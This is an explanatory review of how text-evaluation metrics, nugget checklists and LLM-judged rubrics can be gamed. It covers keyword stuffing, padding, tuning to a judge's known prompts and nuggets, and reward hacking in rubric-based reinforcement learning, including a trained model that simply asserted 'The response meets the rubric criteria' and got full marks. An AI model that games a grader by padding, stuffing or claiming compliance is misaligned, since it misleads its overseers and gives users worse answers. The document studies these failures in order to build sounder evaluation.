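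Stronger models were not always safer in the several studies that compared models of different strength. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on keywords, but in the near-empty answer tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrongly accepted 12.6% of answers on average, compared with 66.8% for the 72-billion version. Strength also can't be the main reason for the favourable results of Khatore and colleagues, since three of their four graders had at most 7 billion parameters.

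The manipulated texts also differed. Alaofi and colleagues inserted words certain to match the query. The answer-matching study gave the models writing long or vague responses only the question, so they could not deliberately copy words from the reference. Only the prompt for contradictory responses included the answer options, with an instruction to give a wrong option alongside the best one. None of these experiments gave a judge the reference together with something like Answer B, which lists the reference's keywords with no statement connecting them. Khatore and colleagues also used the same few prompts for every question, and they list attacks that adapt to the grader as future work. The chatbot trained by Deriu and colleagues could adapt, because it received a score for each reply and used it to change its next attempts.

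## Padding to satisfy checklists of facts and criteria

Checklist graders, which add up the expected facts or qualities they find in an answer, have the same weakness as word-level recall. Repeating an item doesn't raise the score, but a writer who doesn't know what is on the list scores best by mentioning anything that might be on it.

### The TREC formula

Grading by nuggets dates back to the 2003 question-answering contest at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organizes. The contest included questions like "What is feng shui?", which no single name or date can answer. Lin and Demner-Fushman describe the procedure in *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*. An assessor read the answers from all the competing systems, did some research, and wrote a list of nuggets. A nugget was "vital" if a good answer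 had to contain it and "okay" if it was worthwhile but not essential. The list for the Cassini space probe had eight of each. The assessor then marked which nuggets each answer expressed, regardless of wording.

The organizers wanted to penalize wordy answers. Ordinary precision would have required the total number of facts in each answer, and in a pilot study assessors found these impossible to count, so the formula uses length instead. Let *v* be the number of vital nuggets that the answer contains, *V* the number of vital nuggets on the list, *k* the number of okay nuggets in the answer, and ℓ its length in characters without spaces. Each nugget found earns an allowance of 100 characters:

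$$R = \frac{v}{V}, \qquad \alpha = 100\,(v+k), \qquad P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell \le \alpha \\ \alpha/\ell & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The final score is a version of F1 in which β sets how much more recall matters than precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1. TREC used β = 5 in 2003 and switched to 3 the next year, because 5 had favoured recall too heavily.

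Suppose the list for the bread question has three vital nuggets: yeast ferments sugar, this releases carbon dioxide, and the gas puffs up the dough. The honest answer, A, states all three in 60 characters. The table compares it with a padded version, which adds 540 characters on the history of baking, and a cut version, which stops before "that puffs up the dough".

| Answer | Length | Recall | Precision | Score, β = 5 | Score, β = 3 | Score, β = 1 |
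|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, padded | 600 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| A, cut short | 41 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Making the answer ten times as long lowers its score by 0.04 or 0.09 points under the official settings, while leaving out one vital fact lowers it by more than 0.30. The complete answer could grow to 1,650 characters with β = 3, or 4,050 with β = 5, before its score fell to that of the answer missing the fact. A contestant unsure whether a fact was on the list therefore had good reason to include it.

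Three nuggets allow 300 characters, so A can add 240 more without penalty. Okay nuggets don't count towards recall but still add 100 characters each to the allowance, so a minor fact that takes 40 characters leaves room for 60 characters of any other text.

Because people did the matching, a list of keywords was unlikely to score well. Lin and Demner-Fushman then automated that step with Pourpre, a program that gives each nugget partial credit for the share of its words that appear together in one passage of the answer. Keyword stuffing can therefore earn a high score again. If the three bread nuggets are "yeast ferments sugar", "releases carbon dioxide" and "inflates dough", the keyword list, B, contains every word and scores 1.00. Answer A has two of the three words in each of the first two nuggets and one of the two in the last, for a recall of 0.61 and a score of 0.64 with β = 3.

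Pourpre still ranked the contest entries much as the assessors did. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, its best version reached 0.88 for 2003, 0.83 for 2004 and 0.71 for 2005. Like Answer A, one 2005 entry did poorly under Pourpre, Lin and Demner-Fushman report, although the assessors gave it the highest score of the year. A trained librarian had written it, summarizing the documents instead of copying sentences from them as nearly all the systems did.

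### Nugget recall and its companions

Language models now match nuggets to answers, and often write the nuggets too. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most recent methods then measure nugget recall, the share of the list that an answer covers. One of them, AutoNuggetizer, ranked the systems at a 2024 TREC contest much as manual grading did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But plain recall has no penalty for excess length, not even the mild one in the 2003 formula.

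A list of nuggets can contain duplicates. If one nugget gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another gives it as 93 meters, a single sentence may earn credit twice. Li and colleagues write nuggets as questions with sets of acceptable answers, which lets them merge such duplicates into one item.

Some designs add a second measure. ARGUE, a framework for grading reports that cite their sources, combines nugget recall with sentence precision, which measures whether the cited documents support each factual statement. Auto-ARGUE, a version that uses a language model as judge, has further measures. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, define two of them as

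$$\text{relevant sentences} = \frac{\text{sentences that contain a nugget}}{\text{all sentences}}, \qquad \text{nugget density} = \frac{\text{nuggets covered}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Three hypothetical reports on bread contain only true sentences with good citations. The concise one has three sentences with one nugget each. The padded one adds seven sentences on the history of baking, and the repetitive one states each of the original three sentences three times.

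| Measure | Concise | Padded | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nugget recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Citation support | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relevant sentences | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Nugget density | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Checking citations catches invented claims but not unnecessary ones. The share of relevant sentences falls when an answer is padded with irrelevant sentences, but not when it repeats relevant ones. Nugget density, the number of nuggets per sentence, falls in both cases, but it also rewards cramming, because several nuggets in one sentence can push it above 1. If a lenient judge accepted Answer B as one sentence that covers all three nuggets, its density would be 3.

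Another approach is to list unwanted content. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) sorts nuggets into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". An answer loses credit for including "avoid" nuggets, which are wrong, off-topic or otherwise undesirable. This would lower the padded report's score only if the history of baking were on the "avoid" list. An expert compiles the list while reading answers from existing systems, so it should cover the kinds of padding those systems produce, but a model trained later could pad differently. The lists are part of a prototype annotation tool, and Dietz doesn't test them on padded answers.

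### Writing to a known checklist

A writer who knows what the list contains, or how the judge checks it, doesn't have to guess what will score well. *Insider Knowledge* measures how much this knowledge can help, using a report-writing system called Crucible. The task came from a 2024 TREC contest and consisted of 19 requests for reports based on news in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. People had written 10 to 20 nuggets for each request without help from a language model.

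Crucible works backwards from the expected grading. It retrieves documents, drafts its own question-and-answer nuggets, and searches the documents for a passage that answers each question. A language model condenses each passage into one sentence with a citation. The sentences the model is most confident in go into the report. Auto-ARGUE then graded the reports against the official nuggets, using Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that Crucible ran on.

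Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible progressively more inside information:

| What the system's designers knew | How they used it | Effect on Auto-ARGUE's scores |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluation measures | Built each report from nuggets and cited sentences | 16% to 100% above GINGER, a nugget-based system designed for another contest |
| The judge's prompts | Discarded sentences that the judge's citation check rejected | Citation support up 18% to 20% |
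| The official nuggets | Used them in place of Crucible's own list | Nugget recall up 44% to 59% |
| The prompts and the nuggets | Did both | 0.97 to 0.99 on all the measures |

The comparison with GINGER is the weakest of these because the two systems differ in other ways besides what their designers knew about the evaluation. The other rows compare versions of Crucible. Filtering with the judge's prompts generally lowered nugget recall, since the filter only removes sentences, but raised the other measures.

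The near-perfect scores don't mean the reports were near-perfect, and Dietz and colleagues say they don't regard the scores as real achievements. When they compared a report from the basic system with one from a system that had used both secrets, they could not agree on which contained more relevant facts, though one of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy. Results from TREC's 2025 contests raise similar doubts about the judge. In a contest graded by Auto-ARGUE, filtering the citations raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered variants scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another contest, where people checked the citations, the group's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the automatic scores were too close to the maximum to show differences like those.

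This is a different problem from keyword stuffing. Each of Crucible's sentences makes sense on its own and cites exactly one document, and the system drops sentences that differ only in common words and word endings (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Without the judge's prompts, about 80% of its sentences contained an official nugget. A reader might well find such a report useful, but its score no longer indicates how the system would do on a list that its designers hadn't seen.

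This can happen without a leak. Ten systems in one of the 2025 contests used Crucible with Llama. When Li and colleagues had Llama write the grading nuggets as well, those ten systems got inflated scores, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.32 with the ranking from human-written nuggets. With nuggets written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was 0.73. Llama's nuggets were also less tailored to each request, so the shared model may not explain the whole difference.

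### Rubrics as training rewards

A model in reinforcement learning never sees the checklist, but it can learn much of what the list rewards from thousands of scores. Developers now train models this way on medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. An LLM judge applies each question's rubric, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

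$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g* is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and the answer gets credit for avoiding it. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on, all the weights were positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Faults could still lower the reward through criteria such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements".

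The reward can rise without a better answer, either because the judge credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet or because the judge correctly applies a rubric that leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these two causes.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results without influencing the training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

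### When the judge is wrong

To find judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. This measure is cautious because it requires all three to agree.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
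|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The panel therefore disagreed with most of the credit that the model learned to earn from the weak judge late in training. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the run with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. The run with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

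The panel isn't a perfect standard either. On a separate set of answers, Mahmoud and colleagues found that its members matched human experts' pass or fail labels about as well as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. Some of the 15% to 28% of the stronger judge's credits that the panel rejected may therefore be ordinary disagreement between graders of similar quality. That explanation doesn't fit the weak judge, which matched the experts less well and had a growing share of its credits rejected during training.

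The researchers also had a language model explain each of the judge's 53,447 errors, and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left unsaid. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related concept or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. Mentions of the general topic accounted for 21% of all cases, and a list like Answer B would need this kind of error to get credit. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

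Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers *o* to each question, and measure how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(o \mid \text{question}) - \log p(o \mid \text{question, rubric})\big] \text{ per token}$$

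The closer Δ is to zero, the more closely the model's writing without the rubric matches what it would write with it. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of it. Under the weak judge, the training reward gave no such signal to stop. But because Δ tracks how well the model has absorbed the rubric, it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

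The same check gives an idea of how much seeing the checklist helps a model. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the medical rubric. Without the rubric, the model started at 0.25 and never scored above 0.38 during training with the weak judge.

### When the rubric is incomplete

The second comparison used strong judges and varied only whether they graded by the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical run with the stronger training judge and compared the trained model's answers with those of the base model it started from. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading by the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without it. By majority vote, excluding ties, the shares were 86% and 82% of 432 prompts. On 304 of those prompts (70%), the majority preferred the trained model when using the rubric and the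 base model when judging without it.

Judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

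Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The only quality that improved was their coverage of what the question called for.

The judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the base model's shorter answers, and a different prompt could have produced a smaller gap. Still, the wording alone is unlikely to explain the large drops in conciseness and relevance. All three judges agreed on the direction of every change.

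Other runs followed the same pattern to different degrees. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge thus reduced the drop by more than half in both fields. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model beat the base model on only 37.6% of prompts when judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they can't say how much these results would vary if the training were repeated.

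They suggest this happens because the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into presence-based criteria, which require an answer to contain something, and absence-based criteria, which require it to avoid errors or unwanted content. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. An answer with every expected item and every listed fault would therefore score about 0.90, while one with half the expected items and no faults would score about 0.54.

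The imbalance arises because someone writing criteria can list the facts that a good answer should state, but not every way in which an answer might be bloated or misleading. Training raised the share of presence-based criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can append unchanged to every answer.

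Mahmoud and colleagues state that the link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is correlational. For the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than from less accurate ones. Comparing each prompt with itself controls for question difficulty but not for training time, and any two things that change steadily during training will be correlated. Establishing a cause would require training models on rubrics with different proportions of presence-based criteria and comparing the results.

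The decline was milder on HealthBench, where the trained model's answers lost 0.24 points of overall quality and 1.38 of conciseness. HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, at 76.1% presence-based and 22.5% absence-based, but they can't explain the difference, because the same model was trained on the original rubrics and the judges who gave those ratings didn't use HealthBench's. The milder decline must therefore come from the questions.

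### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a rubric usually rewards the same things at every training step. If many rubrics contain a criterion like "well-organized", a model can earn those points on all of them by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. To counter this, they randomly leave out some of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. They grade all the model's answers to one question in that step on the same criteria, because the training method rewards each answer relative to the others in its group.

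They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check progress on separate test questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in percent, for the largest, 8-billion-parameter model. The gap is how much higher GPT-4o-mini scored the same answers late in training.

| Test set | Criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average over steps 400 to 600 | Gap between judges |
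|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| HealthBench-Hard | about half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| ResearchQA | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA | about half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline without stopping it. On ResearchQA, the ordinary run lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, and the run that dropped about half the criteria lost 16.4. The benefit was less consistent for the smallest model, which gained nothing on HealthBench-Hard when trained on about half the criteria. Stopping early would have helped more than dropping criteria did. The ordinary run was at 67.5 on ResearchQA around step 200, ten points above the dropout run's late average. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, so a developer needs a second measurement to know when to stop, while dropping criteria needs no extra calls to a judge.

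Randomly dropping criteria is less effective when a rubric has several versions of the same criterion. If each of three near-duplicates has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which improved the stronger judge's scores further at the same dropout rate.

Dropout is unlikely to fix an incomplete rubric. If 90% of a rubric's criteria check for the presence of something, then on average so will 90% of a randomly chosen half, and dropout can't select a criterion that nobody wrote. The gains in the table were also measured using rubrics, though with a better judge applying them. The experiment is evidence that dropout makes a weak judge harder to exploit, but it doesn't show whether readers would find the answers less padded.

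### Asking for evidence

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to get credit by claiming to deserve it. The model first imitated answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained on the rubric reward for a set of science questions. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that its answer presented the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the answer a perfect score.

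By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of this model's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it not to credit mere claims of correctness or compliance. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Before its reward training, a second model had practiced by writing its own answers while a larger model that could see the rubric guided its choice of each word. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its score went from 0.894 to 0.889.

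That result came from changing only the instruction. For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues used a stricter procedure with a different judge, GPT-4o-mini. For any criterion about content, the judge had to quote the text that met it, and the researchers checked that the quotation appeared in the answer.

Requiring the judge to quote the answer protects well against empty claims, since they give it nothing to quote. It might also help with criteria that have several parts, if the judge must quote something for each part. It does little against padding. The trained medical model in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues wrote long answers that contained more of the listed items, and a judge could have quoted them. A judge can also quote a false statement as easily as a true one, so it could find a quotation for most of the expected facts in Answer D, which is stuffed, padded and wrong about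 why dough rises.

### Changing the rubric

If the rubric misses something, the direct repair is to rewrite it before training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest weighting the categories differently or adding criteria against specific faults, but they leave both to future work. Yang and colleagues mention an existing method, RIFL, that appends a fixed set of criteria penalizing known failures, and note that someone has to write those criteria.

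The medical results allow a rough estimate of how much weight such a criterion would need. Training raised the total share of the rubric that answers met from 29.2% to 42.7%. Suppose the rubric gains one criterion against padding, with a share *v* of the total weight, and that the base model always meets it and the trained model never does. The two models then get equal scores when

$$0.292\,(1-v) + v = 0.427\,(1-v)$$

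which gives *v* = 0.12. One criterion would need about 12% of the weight to cancel the advantage of the longer answers, more than the 8.6% that all the absence-based criteria had between them. A token line about conciseness at the end of a 26-item rubric would probably not change what the model learns.

If brevity is given more weight, a model can meet that criterion by leaving out facts that a patient needs. Rubrics written in advance can also miss faults that appear only after a model starts adapting to the rubrics. For this reason, Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work on updating rubrics during training and list such updating among the next experiments to try.

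## Why an aggregate score can hide a degenerate answer

The medical rubric, where a single criterion against padding needed about 12% of the weight, is one case of a general problem. A grader that adds up several signals (separate measurements of an answer, such as recall or readability) lets a high value on one make up for a low value on another, which is called compensation. An aggregate score is one number made by combining signals, averaging over many answers, or both. Combining and averaging can each hide a degenerate answer, and so can a metric's correlation with human ratings, which is the usual evidence that the metric works.

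### Combining signals

Suppose a grader measures three signals on the bread answers, each from 0 to 1. For keyword coverage it looks for "yeast", "sugar", "carbon", "dioxide" and "dough", and both the honest answer, A, and the keyword list, B, contain all five. F1 is 0.50 for A and 0.89 for B. Readability is 1 for A and 0 for B. If readability has weight *w* and the other two signals split the rest equally, the totals are

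$$A = \frac{1.0+0.50}{2}(1-w) + w, \qquad B = \frac{1.0+0.89}{2}(1-w)$$

B scores higher whenever

$$0.195\,(1-w) > w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w < \frac{0.195}{1.195} \approx 0.163$$

The unreadable list, B, scores higher than A if readability carries less than about 16% of the weight. At 10%, B gets 0.85 and A gets 0.78, and a reader who sees only the 0.85 can't tell that one of B's three component scores was zero.

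Three equal weights would avoid this, but adding more signals can bring the problem back:

| Signal | Answer A (honest) | Answer B (keyword list) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword coverage | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Readability | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **Mean of these three** | **0.83** | **0.63** |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| **Mean of all five** | **0.71** | **0.74** |

Readability still has 20% of the weight in the five-signal version, but B wins because it also scores higher on the two new signals. These raise the break-even weight for readability from 16% to 22%.

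A real readability measure would also probably show a smaller gap between the answers. If it scored A only 0.5 higher than B, the break-even weight in the three-signal version would be 0.195/0.695, or 28%.

Putting every signal on the same scale doesn't settle how to weight them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that rescaling a measure changes its numerical range but not what a difference means. A 0.39 gain in F1 cancels a 0.39 loss in readability in an equally weighted sum, even if readers would reject the trade. Similarly, the rubric-trained medical model's answers gained coverage but became less accurate and much less concise.

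Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, call the idea of a single reliable number a myth. They cite an analysis of summaries that people rated separately for language quality and coverage of the source. The two ratings had almost no correlation, but summaries needed good language to get high coverage ratings. A program that counts keywords doesn't require good language, so B can get full marks for coverage.

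### Averaging metrics that respond to the same words

Researchers often report several metrics in the hope that one will catch what another misses. This works only if the metrics make different mistakes. Suppose *k* metrics have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the metrics leaves this share of the error variance:

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

If the errors of any two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five metrics leaves 84% of the error variance of a single metric, and averaging more can't reduce it below 80%. Averaging works particularly badly against keyword stuffing, which pushes all the overlap metrics in the same direction. The average of recall, precision and F1 is 0.51 for answer A and 0.90 for answer B, so B leads by about as much as it does on F1 alone.

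*The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) measured how similarly common metrics rank competing systems. It used about 270,000 scores from nine datasets covering dialogue, image description, summarization and translation. On average, two automatic metrics disagreed on the order of 20% of system pairs. An automatic metric and a human rating disagreed on 35%, and two human ratings of different qualities disagreed on 16%.

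Colombo and colleagues then trained a model to predict human ratings from all the automatic metrics together. Its correlation with the actual ratings rarely exceeded 0.4 on new data. Newer metrics based on language models, such as BERTScore, added little to the old ones. This may be because such metrics remain sensitive to shared words and can wrongly score sentences that look similar but differ in meaning, according to work that Gehrmann and colleagues review. The comparison by Colombo and colleagues doesn't include LLM judges, which make some different mistakes.

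For these reasons, Gehrmann and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of metric. For most tasks, they suggest a learned similarity metric and at least one metric based on question answering or on whether the text follows from its source. But in 2021, every paper that introduced a summarization model at the main conferences reported ROUGE, and 69% reported nothing else.

### A score adjusted for repetition

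Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, studied what happens when a developer relies on ordinary metrics to choose a model's settings. The setting in question was the repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already generated. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate *i* a raw score *x*, which it converts to a probability. Leaving out the setting for randomness, the formula is

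$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\theta_j}}$$

where θ is the penalty for tokens already used and 1 for all others. A penalty of 1.0 has no effect.

The researchers tested twelve open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on two sets of questions and one set of Chinese-to-English translations. They raised the penalty from 1.0 in steps of 0.02, up to 1.3 for questions and 1.1 for translations. They then compared the penalty that gave the best ordinary score *P* (an F1, BERTScore or COMET) with the one that gave the best repetition-aware performance, or RAP:

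$$\text{RAP} = P\,(1-RR)^3, \qquad RR = \frac{\text{repeated characters}}{\text{all characters}}$$

The repetition ratio, *RR*, doesn't count the first copy of each phrase. In one example, a model correctly names both of Panama's currencies but repeats one of them and adds a string of dots. The answer's accuracy is 100%, but 37% of its text is repetition, which lowers its RAP to 24.63%.

In all but one of the eight cases they plot in detail, the ordinary metric and RAP selected different penalties. The clearest example is Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on a set of 500 questions. The last column and the lower repetition figure in this table follow from the published results:

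| Score used to choose the penalty | Penalty chosen | BERTScore F1 | Repeated text | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 1.0 | 0.264 | 6.07% | 0.219 |
| RAP | 1.1 | 0.261 | 0.07% | 0.260 |

Choosing by BERTScore favored the setting with no repetition penalty, which scored 0.003 higher but produced over eighty times as much repetition. With Llama-3-8B, choosing by RAP cut repetition by 93.1% on one set of questions and 73.9% on the other, and lowered the ordinary score by 3.7% on each. A stronger penalty isn't always better. On one set of questions, Phi-3-mini's score dropped sharply above a penalty of 1.14, while Llama-3-8B's improved under the same conditions.

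The cube in the formula is hard to justify independently. Huang and colleagues compared five penalty functions by subtracting the percentage loss in performance from the percentage cut in repetition, and the cubic one did best. This method gives equal weight to a 1% cut in repetition and a 1% loss in performance. That weighting is itself a choice, and a different one could favour a milder function.

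Multiplying also makes it harder, but not impossible, for a high ordinary score to offset repetition. A system with 10% repetition keeps 73% of its ordinary score, so its ordinary score must be 37% higher than that of a system with no repetition for the two to tie.

In the bread example, RAP reduces the F1 of Answer C, which repeats one phrase four times, from 0.27 to about 0.004. Answer B, which has no repetition, stays at 0.89. The program detects repetition by finding identical text that recurs immediately, so it would miss a claim restated in other words. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may also overlook "word salad".

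### Averaging over answers

A developer usually looks at the mean score for a whole test, where a few degenerate answers can disappear or even help. Suppose that 100 answers each score 0.70, and after a change to the model, five of them collapse into keyword lists that score 0.89. The new mean is

$$\frac{95\times 0.70 + 5\times 0.89}{100} = 0.7095$$

The model has got worse, but its score has gone up. The table compares this with a second case, in which the five answers collapse into loops like Answer C, with a score of 0.27.

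| Summary of the 100 scores | All sound | Five keyword lists | Five loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.7095 | 0.6785 |
| 3rd percentile | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 98th percentile | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Answers scoring below 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers flagged by a separate check for lists and loops | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A low percentile, which many developers would check first, exposes the loops but not the keyword lists, because the lists have some of the highest scores. A histogram would show the lists as a separate bar at 0.89, but only because the other 95 scores are identical. If the sound answers followed a bell curve around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, about ten of them would also score above 0.89, and the five lists would not stand out. The change in the mean would also be easy to dismiss, since the standard error of the mean would be about 0.015.

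Counting flagged answers works in both cases if the check uses something other than the score itself, such as whether the answer contains complete sentences. Even then, a check that catches all five lists but wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers would flag about five sound answers as well. Someone would have to read those ten or so answers, but that is much more efficient than reading a random sample, because ten answers drawn at random from the hundred would include none of the lists 58% of the time.

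Comparing each answer with its earlier version can also reveal the collapse. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends such paired comparisons for AI agents, after finding that averages over groups of tasks hid individual improvements and regressions. In the bread example, the comparison would show five answers whose scores had jumped by 0.19. It wouldn't help if the model had produced keyword lists from the start.

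If developers can recognize a type of degenerate answer, they can correct its score before averaging. The translation metric COMET gives some credit to a blank translation. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) compared a real system with a file of empty lines, and in one language pair the real system averaged 0.837 and the empty file 0.335. The paper advises setting the score of every empty output to 0 before averaging. If five of 100 translations were blank and the rest scored 0.837, this correction would lower the mean from 0.812 to 0.795.

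How a developer averages repetition also matters. Huang and colleagues calculate it over all of a model's text, so long answers count for more than short ones. Only 3.8% of one Gemma model's answers contained repetition, but they were so long that repeated text made up 91.53% of its output. In one test of Llama-3-70B, 30% of the answers contained repetition, but it made up 1.29% of the text. RAP would cut the Gemma model's score by more than 99.9% and Llama's by about 4%. Counting affected answers instead would reverse their ranking. Which method is more useful depends on whether a developer is more concerned about rare, extreme loops or frequent, slight ones.

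### What a correlation with human ratings leaves out

Developers use a validation set, a collection of answers that people have already rated, to measure how well a metric's scores correlate with those ratings. If the set contains few degenerate answers, the metric can score all of them wrongly and still correlate well.

Suppose a metric's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with human scores on ordinary answers, and keyword lists then replace 1% of those answers. If the metric scores each list one standard deviation above the average and people score it two below, the correlation falls only to 0.76, which many developers would accept. A test set with no keyword lists would still give 0.80, so it would not reveal the flaw.

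A metric can correlate with human ratings without measuring the answers. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, gives the example of a metric that estimates how easy each question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this metric would correlate with human ratings. The paper concludes that a poor correlation can rule out a metric, but a good one can't establish that the metric measures the right thing.

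Colombo and colleagues suggest that human ratings of different qualities agree because good systems tend to be good at everything. Keyword coverage can benefit from a similar correlation, since ordinary answers with the right words will often be clear and accurate too. Keyword stuffing breaks this correlation by adding the right words without making the answer clearer or more accurate.

Correlations also depend heavily on which systems are in the comparison. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed a 2019 translation contest and removed systems whose human ratings were far from the rest:

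| Metric and language pair | All systems | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| YiSi-2, English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| YiSi-2, English to Russian | −0.77 | 0.13 |

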